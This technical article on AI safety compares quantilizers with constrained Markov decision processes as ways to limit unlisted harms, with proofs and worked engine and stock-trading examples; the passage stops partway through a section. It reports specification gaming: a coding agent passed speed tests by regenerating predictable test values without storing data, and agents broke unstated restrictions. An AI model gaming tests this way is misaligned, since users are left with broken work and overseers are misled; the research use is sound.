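# Cost-agnostic quantilizer bounds and cost-specific constrained MDP guarantees

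## Policies, costs and base behaviour

The designers of an artificial agent usually specify a measure of success for it to increase. They also want it to avoid harm, but they can specify only some of the harms. Two methods of limiting harm differ in how they handle the harms that are left out.

The older method is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a standard formulation in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping each cost on a list within a budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit the framework to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. The other method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source,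 such as a human, might take and picks at random from the top few per cent. This guarantees that every cost, including those nobody thought of, stays within a multiple of what the trusted source would have caused, whereas the CMDP's guarantee covers only the costs on its list. It would be useful to know which lists, if any, give a CMDP the quantilizer's protection, and how much performance the agent gives up for it.

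### Harms that nobody lists

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent whose task was to make one faster. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But nobody had written down that the store must keep the values its clients send, and the agent's version did not keep them. It regenerated the test values, which were predictable.

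Krentsel and colleagues argue that more careful writing cannot permanently close this gap. Much of what people want is tacit, and they can judge a specific behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. Some wishes form only after the fact. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid its first one. Training a model to predict people's judgments does not solve the problem either, because the model can match every past judgment and still be wrong about the next case.

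Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens when an agent's instructions leave out the restrictions. They ran five language models on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and paired each model with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and manages its tools). With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the researchers left the restrictions unstated but still scored against them, completion was 77.5%, compliance was 4.7%, and no run was both complete and compliant. The low compliance is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had supplied tools that reached protected data or overstepped the rules, and an agent cannot reliably obey a rule it has never seen. But completion hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at finished work would not notice that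 a restriction was missing. Leaving out the goal instead reduced completion to 13.8%, which any designer would notice.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of information. It studies objectives that score outcomes and not the actions leading to them. Under the paper's conditions, an objective that stayed safe when a very capable agent pursued it would take an impractically large number of bits to convey, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps running the grid as its human operators do now. This suggests that, instead of using the list, designers can measure the agent's behaviour against the ordinary way of running the grid, because people already live with it.

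### Markov decision processes and policies

Both methods use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe what an agent does over time. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later steps count for less, so a reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

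A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. Such policies are stationary, meaning they don't change from step to step. Considering only stationary policies loses little because, as Achiam and colleagues note, a CMDP always has an optimal stationary policy under mild technical conditions.

A one-step problem is the special case with a single state and a single choice, so a policy is just a probability distribution over actions. Taylor's quantilizer belongs to this setting. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats even whole video games as one-step problems by letting each "action" stand for a complete policy, scored by its return over an episode. This formulation leaves out the structure within the episode.

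### From sums over time to frequencies

A cost function $c(s,a)$ attaches a non-negative number to each state and action, as a measure of harm. To find out how much harm a policy does, one could follow the agent through time and add up the discounted costs. The occupancy measure gives the same answer from a table of frequencies. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

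This is the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contains a small MDP in which an engine has either low or high mileage and each replacement costs 1. Suppose that a low-mileage engine, if kept, has high mileage the next month with probability 1/2, that a high-mileage engine stays that way until replaced, and that replacing an engine gives a low-mileage one the next month. The engine starts with low mileage, and the discount factor is 0.9. A mechanic always keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one with probability 1/2.

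In every month after the first, the mechanic has a chance of exactly 1/2 of finding high mileage, regardless of the previous month's mileage, because half of the low-mileage engines wear out and the coin leaves half of the worn ones unreplaced. The chance of a replacement is therefore 1/4 in each of those months. The discounted total is $0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives 0.225.

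The table below reaches the same result by the other method. It also includes a second cost, a charge of 1 for each month in which someone runs a worn engine, and a second policy, which never replaces anything.

| State and action | Replacement cost | Worn-engine cost | Occupancy: coin toss | Occupancy: never replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 0 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.182 |
| Low mileage, replace | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
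| High mileage, keep | 0 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.818 |
| High mileage, replace | 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

Multiply each occupancy in the coin-toss column by the replacement cost in the same row, add up, and the answer is again 0.225. This is no accident of the numbers. Each visit to a pair $(s,a)$ at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t c(s,a)$ to the total, so one can collect the terms by pair instead of by date:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

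From here on, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ denotes this normalized expected cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same identity for rewards. Many CMDP papers, including *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), leave the total unnormalized, so their figures are larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the engine example, a limit of 2 on the unnormalized discounted total is equivalent to a limit of 0.2 on the normalized one.

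The occupancy column in this identity depends on the policy and not on the cost, so once it is known, a new cost function requires only a new weighted sum over the same four numbers. The table also determines the policy in every state that the agent visits. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) recovers the policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. For the worn engine this gives $0.225/0.45 = 1/2$, which matches the mechanic's coin. Any guarantee about expected cost is therefore a guarantee about $\mu_\pi$, provided that the total cost is a sum of per-step costs. In a one-step problem, where only the first choice counts and $\gamma$ is 0, the occupancy measure is the distribution over actions.

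### The base policy and the proxy utility

The base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the trusted reference behaviour for measuring costs and deviations. In one-step problems it is also called the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. Carey used recorded human play as the base policy. In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used a common model of human driving.

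The proxy utility is the written objective that the agent tries to increase, and it may omit things the designers care about. MIRI's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. In the traffic simulation, the true aim is to keep total commuting time low and the proxy is average speed. This proxy is sensible as long as cars are driven roughly as people drive them, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this link broke down once a learning algorithm optimised the proxy hard, and commuters ended up worse off than under the base policy. On this view, a proxy can be trusted within a certain range of behaviour, which the base policy defines.

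Specified costs are written into the problem, while unspecified costs are left out of it but matter just as much to the designers. Carey defines true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and a hidden implicit reward. When the implicit reward is never positive, its negative is an unspecified cost. If that cost could be anything, no strategy could guarantee good performance, so Carey assumes that the demonstrations incur at most $k$ of it on average. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstration. Vanessa Kosoy makes the same kind of assumption in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, with the limit set at 1.

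Costs must not be negative, because otherwise a disaster and an equally large benefit would cancel out in the base policy's average cost, and a dangerous base policy would look harmless.

### The two guarantees

A $q$-quantilizer draws from the base distribution restricted to its best fraction $q$ by proxy utility, where $q$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Its guarantee, the cost-agnostic bound, is

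$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]}{q} \quad \text{for every cost function } c \ge 0.$$

With $q = 0.1$ the agent causes at most ten times the base policy's expected harm, and with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundred times. A CMDP comes with a list of costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a budget $d_i$ for each, and its guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_i] \le d_i \quad \text{for the listed costs } c_1, \dots, c_m \text{ only.}$$

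Both inequalities bound weighted sums of the same occupancy measure, but they differ in which weights they cover and where the right-hand side comes from.

Suppose the coin-tossing mechanic is the base policy and $q = 1/2$. The cost-agnostic bound then limits replacements to 0.45, twice the mechanic's 0.225. It also limits the running of worn engines to 0.45, without anyone having to specify that cost. Suppose a manager instead sets up a CMDP that limits replacements to 0.2, the figure in the economics survey. The policy that never replaces an engine meets this limit, but it runs a worn engine 0.818 of the time, more than three and a half times as often as the mechanic. Laidlaw and colleagues point to this weakness when they object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward function to writing a good list of constraints.

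For the cost that the manager did list, though, the budget is stricter than the cost-agnostic bound. It allows less than half as much, and the mechanic's own habits would exceed it. The budget stays at 0.2 whether the mechanic was thrifty or wasteful, and it requires no base policy. Someone has to choose it, however, and it is likely to be used up. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the budget, then the best policy within the budget uses all of it. In the survey's problem, that policy replaces a worn engine with probability 0.4074, which brings replacements to exactly 0.2.

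The cost-agnostic bound is relative to the base policy's cost, so a harmful base policy gives a weak bound. If the base policy never causes some harm, the bound is zero and the agent may never cause it either. But if the mechanic never replaced an engine, the base cost of running worn engines would be 0.818, and the bound at $q = 1/2$ would be about 1.64. This bound rules out no policy, because even running a worn engine all of the time has a cost of only 1.

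## How a quantilizer limits every non-negative cost at once

The cost-agnostic bound depends only on how often the agent takes each action compared with the base policy. The proof is short in Taylor's one-step setting.

### The top fraction, exactly

The "best fraction $q$" is a fraction of the base policy's probability, not of the number of actions. An action that the base policy rarely takes uses up very little of that fraction. Splitting an action into a thousand trivial variants changes nothing, because the variants' probabilities add up to the original's.

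Suppose the base policy for MIRI's stock-market agent is the behaviour of a group of human traders, who choose among six plans. The proxy utility $U$ is profit, and $q$ is 0.2.

| Plan | Profit | Base probability | Base probability divided by 0.2 | 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner a small market | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy shares on credit | 6 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Buy bank shares | 4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
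| Buy mining shares | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Buy an index fund | 2 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 |

The two most profitable plans use up 0.10 of the base probability, which leaves room for another 0.10. The bank and mining shares tie for next place and have 0.20 between them, so the quantilizer keeps half of each one's probability. It then divides the probabilities it kept by 0.2 so they add up to 1.

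In general, let $M$ be the threshold: the level of proxy utility at which the count, working down from the top, reaches $q$. Let $B$ be the base probability of all actions strictly better than $M$, and $T$ the base probability of those exactly at $M$, so that $B < q \le B+T$. The $q$-quantilizer is the policy

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{q} & \text{if } U(a) > M,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-B}{T} & \text{if } U(a) = M,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M. \end{cases}$$

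Taylor divides ties in proportion to base probability, as we do here. Carey instead orders tied actions arbitrarily and gives the remaining probability to the last one that fits. The choice affects neither the expected proxy utility nor the guarantee. With $q=1$ the quantilizer is the base policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it picks the best action that the base policy ever takes.

### The bound and its converse

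No action in the table gets more than its base probability divided by $q$. The formula shows that this always holds: actions above the threshold get exactly that much, actions at the threshold get a share of it, and the rest get nothing. This is the density cap,

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Now take any cost function $c \ge 0$, multiply both sides by $c(a)$, and add up over the actions:

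$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,c(a).$$

That is the cost-agnostic bound. The proof uses only one fact about the cost, which is that it is never negative. (Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.)

Suppose that cornering a market causes an average of 100 in damage to other people, which the profit figure leaves out. The traders cause expected damage of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. The quantilizer causes $0.10 \times 100 = 10$, exactly five times as much, so the bound cannot be tightened. An agent that maximized profit would cause 100. If the hidden damage came from index funds instead, the quantilizer would cause none.

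Taylor also proved the converse. Suppose a policy $\pi$ exceeds the cap at some action $a^*$, so that $\pi(a^*) > \pi_{\text{base}}(a^*)/q$. Choose the cost function that assigns 1 to $a^*$ and 0 to every other action. The expected cost is then $\pi(a^*)$ under the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}(a^*)$ under the base, so the policy's expected cost is more than $1/q$ times the base's and violates the bound. The density cap and the cost-agnostic bound are therefore equivalent, so a designer can check the bound by comparing the two distributions, without knowing any costs.

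The same cap can be used to check whether other moderate-looking methods carry the guarantee. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough, does not, although MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of it. An agent that accepts any plan with a profit of at least 6 may corner the market every time, fifty times as often as the traders do. An agent that adds an imitation bonus to its proxy utility and then takes the single action with the highest total has a similar problem. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so choosing any single action breaks the cap for every $q$.

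Best-of-$N$ sampling, a common way of getting better answers from a language model, does satisfy a cap. The developer draws $N$ responses and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. A response can win only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $N$ times its base probability, so expected costs grow by at most a factor of $N$. This bound is weak when $N$ is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that the method is open to reward hacking (high scores for bad responses) when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses. The paper proposes lowering the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain, rather than restricting the sampling.

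### The highest proxy utility within the bound

Quantilizers also have the highest expected proxy utility of any policies that meet the bound. A policy maximizes expected proxy utility by giving the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next highest until no probability is left, and the resulting policy is a quantilizer.

To prove that nothing else does better, let $\pi$ be any policy that meets the cap. Above the threshold the quantilizer is already at the cap, so $\pi_q(a) - \pi(a)$ cannot be negative. Below the threshold the quantilizer gives no probability, so the same difference cannot be positive. In both cases it has the same sign as $U(a)-M$, or is zero, and therefore

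$$\sum_a \big(\pi_q(a)-\pi(a)\big)\big(U(a)-M\big) \ge 0.$$

Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so the terms in $M$ cancel, and what remains is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$.

In the trading example, the quantilizer's expected profit is 6.4, compared with 2.28 for the traders. Best-of-5 sampling also limits every cost to five times the base's, but its expected profit is slightly lower than the quantilizer's, at about 5.81, because the five plans it draws are sometimes all poor.

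Financial mathematics contains the same result under another name. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of an uncertain quantity is its average over the most extreme share of outcomes. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves that CVaR equals the highest expectation one can reach by reweighting the outcomes under a density cap, including cases where the threshold falls in the middle of a block of tied outcomes. In the notation used here,

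$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] = M + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\max(U-M,\,0)\big],$$

which for the traders gives $4 + 0.48/0.2 = 6.4$ again. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) writes the mirror image as a linear programme, in which the weights move towards the worst outcomes under the same kind of cap. There the reweighting is a cautious way of valuing a gamble, whereas a quantilizer actually acts on the new weights.

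### An adversary who chooses the error

In 2016 Taylor reinterpreted the result as a game. The agent has a proxy utility $U$, but the true utility $U^*$ is unknown. The designers know only that the two differ by at most $k$ on average over the base policy's actions. An adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst $U^*$ within that bound. The agent tries to maximize the true utility it can guarantee, and it may decline to act, which is worth zero.

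The adversary has no reason to set $U^*$ above $U$ anywhere, since that would use up some of the permitted error and help the agent. The error is therefore a non-negative cost, $c = U - U^*$, with a base expectation of at most $k$. The most damaging choice is to put all of it on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. A policy $\pi$ can then guarantee

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - k\,\max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}.$$

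Among policies whose largest factor is $1/q$, the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. Some quantilizer is therefore the best answer to the adversary. It guarantees $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - k/q$, and the agent should act only if this is positive.

The formula also gives a way to choose $q$. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 in the trading example. With $q = 0.02$, the agent always corners the market, and its guarantee is $20 - 25 = -5$. Imitating the traders ($q = 1$) guarantees 1.78. The best choice is $q = 0.3$, which guarantees about 3.93. If $k$ is more than 2.28, the traders' average profit, no value of $q$ gives a positive guarantee and the agent should do nothing. If all the plans earned about the same, a smaller $q$ would increase the possible loss and gain almost nothing, so imitation would be best.

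The online post *infrafunctions and robust optimization* uses this worst-case view to answer an old objection to agents that randomize. An ordinary utility maximizer has a reason to randomize only among options it ranks equal first, so it would remove any other randomness if it could rewrite itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related problem that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. The post replaces the single utility function with a set of them and scores each policy by its worst expected result over the set. Any single action scores badly because the set includes a function that drops sharply at exactly that action. Spreading the probability over many actions limits the damage, so randomizing scores better by the agent's own criterion. One commenter objected that this argument avoids most of the difficulty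 by assuming a limit on the error. If the base policy often builds new optimizers, and those turn out badly, the limit does not hold.

### What the base policy has to be like

The bound is useful only if the base policy's own expected cost is small. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But it also describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the trading example, lowering $q$ from 0.3 to 0.02 raises the expected profit from 5.6 to 20, but it also raises the chance of cornering the market from about 7% to 100%, which a designer who watched only the profits would not see.

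*Embedded Agency* also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error. In the comments on *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a reader argues that measuring a base policy's average harm requires running it many times, which means sampling its most dangerous behaviour too. This is less of a problem when the base policy is human behaviour, because people are already acting and the results are on record. Even so, a disaster that people cause once in a million decisions is unlikely to appear in a record of ten thousand, and a 0.01-quantilizer could cause it once in ten thousand decisions.

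In practice, the base policy will often be a model trained to imitate people, which introduces its own errors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related safeguard, a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It shows that if the base is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, staying close to the model does not ensure staying close to the trusted policy. Such a model must assign some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. The same weakness affects quantilizers. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to something that no human would do, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it a tenth of the time. The bound still holds relative to the model, but it may not hold relative to the trusted person.

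A very accurate model has a different drawback. If it predicts a single action with probability 0.999, a 0.01-quantilizer will take that action at least 90% of the time, even if the alternatives have much higher proxy utility. The agent is then safe if the person is, but not much more useful than the person.

The cap on an action's probability is zero if the base policy never takes that action. Carey proves that this is necessary, because such an action could have a hidden loss of any size without affecting the base policy's average, so there is no limit to how badly a policy that gives it any probability can do. The guarantee covers only the one choice that the agent quantilizes, and according to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

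### When unlisted rewards can be positive

So far, the proxy has left out only harms. Carey considers the case where it may also leave out benefits. Let $I(a)$ be the hidden reward of action $a$, negative for harms and positive for benefits, and suppose as before that the demonstrations lose at most $k$ on average, so that $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[I] \ge -k$. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden benefits and harms can be.

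Suppose first that no action has a hidden benefit of more than $b$, while harms can be of any size. The quantity $b - I(a)$ is then a non-negative cost, and its base expectation is at most $b + k$. The ordinary bound limits the quantilizer to $(b+k)/q$ of it, and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[I] \ge -\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With $b=0$ this is Taylor's original guarantee. The extra term appears because benefits in the demonstrations can offset harms in the average. For $q = 0.1$ and $k=1$, the worst hidden loss is 10 with no hidden benefits, 19 if an action can have a hidden benefit of 1, and 100 if it can have one of 10. Carey shows that a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, but that guarantee weakens quickly as the possible hidden benefit grows.

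If instead the hidden harm of any action is at most $b$, while benefits can be of any size, quantilizing with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 is no longer best. If the agent moves probability away from the demonstrations, the adversary can put the full harm $b$ on the actions the agent moved towards and hide this with benefits on the actions the agent neglected. The possible loss grows in proportion to the probability moved, so if moving a little is worthwhile, moving all of it to the best action is better. The agent should therefore either maximize the proxy, which guarantees $\max_a U(a) - b$, or imitate, which guarantees $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[U] - k$. (Carey's theorem as printed puts every strategy below both figures, but the proof supports only that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger one.) For the trading agent with $k = 0.5$, maximizing gives the better guarantee as long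 as no plan's hidden harm exceeds 18.22.

If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose that holding cash has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and cornering a market has a hidden harm of 20,000. These contribute $+400$ and $-400$ to the traders' average, so the demonstrations look harmless. But the 0.2-quantilizer never holds cash and corners the market a tenth of the time, for an expected loss of 2,000. Scaling up both numbers makes the loss arbitrarily large, and Carey shows that the adversary can do this to any policy that differs from the base at all.

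| Hidden reward of each action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most $b$, harms unlimited | Quantilize | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}b$ |
| At least $-b$, benefits unlimited | Maximize the proxy or imitate | The larger of $\max_a U(a) - b$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[U] - k$ |
| No limit either way | Imitate | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[U] - k$ |

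Taylor worried that real life might resemble the last row. Small actions can have very large consequences much later, as when a delayed train changes who meets whom. Perhaps most ordinary actions are either very good or very bad in the long run, and people do tolerably well only because the two balance out. If we count as cost only how much worse an action is than doing nothing, the base policy's expected cost is enormous, and its equally enormous benefits do not reduce it. The cost-agnostic bound still holds, but it allows an expected cost of up to $1/q$ times that enormous amount and does not guarantee that the quantilizer keeps any of the benefits.

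How much this matters in practice depends on whether the long-run consequences are related to the proxy. If they are unrelated to profit, choosing more profitable plans should leave the balance of harms and benefits roughly unchanged, and the quantilizer would do about as well in the long run as the traders. But if the proxy happens to favour harmful actions over beneficial ones, the quantilizer could do worse. The bound does not rule this out, and a designer who does not know the long-run consequences cannot check for it.

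## What a constrained MDP promises and which costs it leaves free

A quantilizer caps the frequency of every action separately, whereas a CMDP caps only a few weighted sums of those frequencies, one for each cost on its list. Within those caps, the agent can arrange the frequencies in whatever way earns the most reward. The amount of harm this allows depends on the list and on how the environment moves from one state to the next.

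### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

Searching directly for the best policy within a set of budgets looks difficult. The search becomes a linear programme if the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure. A linear programme maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve it. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the version for discounted costs. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, and with a reward to maximize, it is

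$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le d_i \quad \text{for every listed cost } c_i.$$

The equations in the middle are the flow equations. The left side is how often the agent is in state $s'$, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. For the mechanic who replaces worn engines on a coin toss, the left side for high mileage is $0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45$, and the right side is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.225)$, which is also 0.45. Without the flow equations, the programme would allow the mechanic to keep a low-mileage engine all of the time, which is impossible because engines wear out. Conversely, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes, every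 non-negative table that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy.

Each budget adds one inequality, which is enough to rule out dynamic programming, the usual way of solving an MDP. Dynamic programming works out the best action in each state separately, but a budget ties the states together, because a replacement in one state uses up an allowance that the agent might have used in another.

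### Four actions and their prices

In a one-step example with four actions, the flow equations only require the action probabilities to add up to 1. One budget applies to a cost of 1 for taking action C, and the other to a cost of 1 for taking action D. The budgets are 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D, ten times the rates at which the base policy takes them.

| Action | Utility | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | CMDP, budget on C | CMDP, budget on D | CMDP, both budgets |
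|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility | | 1.54 | 3.8 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A budget on C alone has no effect. The agent always takes D, 100 times as often as the base policy does, so any unlisted harm from D also grows by a factor of 100. A budget on D alone moves most of the probability to C, the next best action, which the agent then takes 18 times as often as the base policy does. With both budgets, the remaining 0.4 goes to B, and the CMDP's optimal policy is the quantilizer. A and B need no budgets because ten times the base probability of each is more than 1.

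Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. Each listed cost gets a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$, which the agent pays out of its reward, and the budgets enter only as a constant:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i\Big] + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i.$$

For fixed prices $\lambda_i$, the inner problem is reward maximization with reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. Its value is never below the best reward within the budgets, since a policy that keeps to the budgets loses at most $\sum_i \lambda_i d_i$ in penalties and that amount is added back. The right prices are therefore those that minimize this value. With only the budget on D, a price of 5 gives $5 + 0.5 = 5.5$ and a price of 7 gives $4 + 0.7 = 4.7$. The minimum is at a price of 6, where the value is $4 + 0.6 = 4.6$, the same as in the table. This price is also the reward gained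 per unit of extra budget, so raising the budget by 0.01 moves that much probability from C to D and gains 0.06. With both budgets, the prices are 8 for D and 2 for C. With only the budget on C, the price is 0, because the agent has no use for C anyway.

With a penalty of 6, D is worth $10 - 6 = 4$, the same as C. The agent is indifferent between them, so only the budget determines that it takes D a tenth of the time. With a penalty of 5.9 the best policy is always D, and with 6.1 it is always C. The mixture is the best policy within the budget, but no penalty makes it the only optimal policy. If the agent could not randomize, it would have to take C every time, for a utility of 4 instead of 4.6.

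Training algorithms usually find the Lagrange multipliers by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the basic scheme, which raises a multiplier while the agent is over the corresponding limit and lowers it while the agent is under. In the four-action example, this would make the agent swing between C and D as the multiplier crosses 6. They met a similar difficulty in a small problem of their own, where the method found the right answer only with enough damping on the multiplier.

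Randomizing is a general feature of CMDPs. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) note this in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* for problems with a single state, where the best policy randomizes over actions. But the amount of randomness is limited. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomizes. In the example, one budget leads to two actions and two budgets to three. The mechanic with one budget needs to randomize in only one of the two states.

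Constraining only a few costs limits how closely a CMDP can imitate a quantilizer. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly among 1,000 actions. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses evenly among 100 of them, each at ten times its base rate. A CMDP with three budgets has an optimal policy that uses at most four actions, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/4 or more, which is at least 250 times its base rate. This is true whichever three costs the designers constrain.

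### Which unlisted costs a budget limits

The budgets also limit some unlisted costs. Solving the same linear programme with an unlisted cost $c$ in place of the reward gives the most harm that a policy could do within the budgets. The dual of that programme gives the best upper bound and shows how it follows from the constraints.

Look for prices $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and a number $V(s)$ for each state such that, for every state and action,

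$$c(s,a) \le \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

Now take any policy, multiply both sides by $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, and add up. The left side becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ and the first term on the right becomes $\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_i]$. To simplify the terms in $V$, collect them by state:

$$\sum_{s'} V(s')\Big[\sum_a \mu_\pi(s',a) - \gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a)\Big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{s'}\rho(s')V(s').$$

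The equality is the flow equation. If the policy keeps to its budgets, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i.$$

Every choice of $\lambda$ and $V$ that satisfies the first inequality gives a valid bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the best possible. By strong duality, a linear programme with an optimal solution has the same optimal value as its dual, so some policy within the budgets causes exactly as much of $c$ as the smallest bound allows. The bound holds for every reward function.

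The price $\lambda_i$ is the amount of unlisted harm that one unit of listed cost $i$ can account for. $V(s)$ is an allowance for harm that can follow from being in state $s$ without any further listed cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls such numbers shadow prices on the flow equations. A budget therefore helps only with costs that the listed costs and the dynamics dominate. If the agent can reach a state where it can do harm indefinitely at no listed cost, the allowance has to cover all of that harm, and the budget makes no difference to it.

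The engine example contains all these cases. Suppose the only budget limits replacements to 0.2, and consider three costs the manager did not list, each charging 1 per month.

| Unlisted cost | Highest value with no budget | Highest value with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapping a worn engine | 0.310 | 0.200 |
| Running a low-mileage engine | 0.690 | 0.509 |
| Running a worn engine | 0.818 | 0.818 |

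Scrapping a worn engine always counts as a replacement, so the exchange rate is 1, no allowance is needed, and the budget applies unchanged. Even without a budget limit, the figure could not exceed 0.310, because engines take time to wear out.

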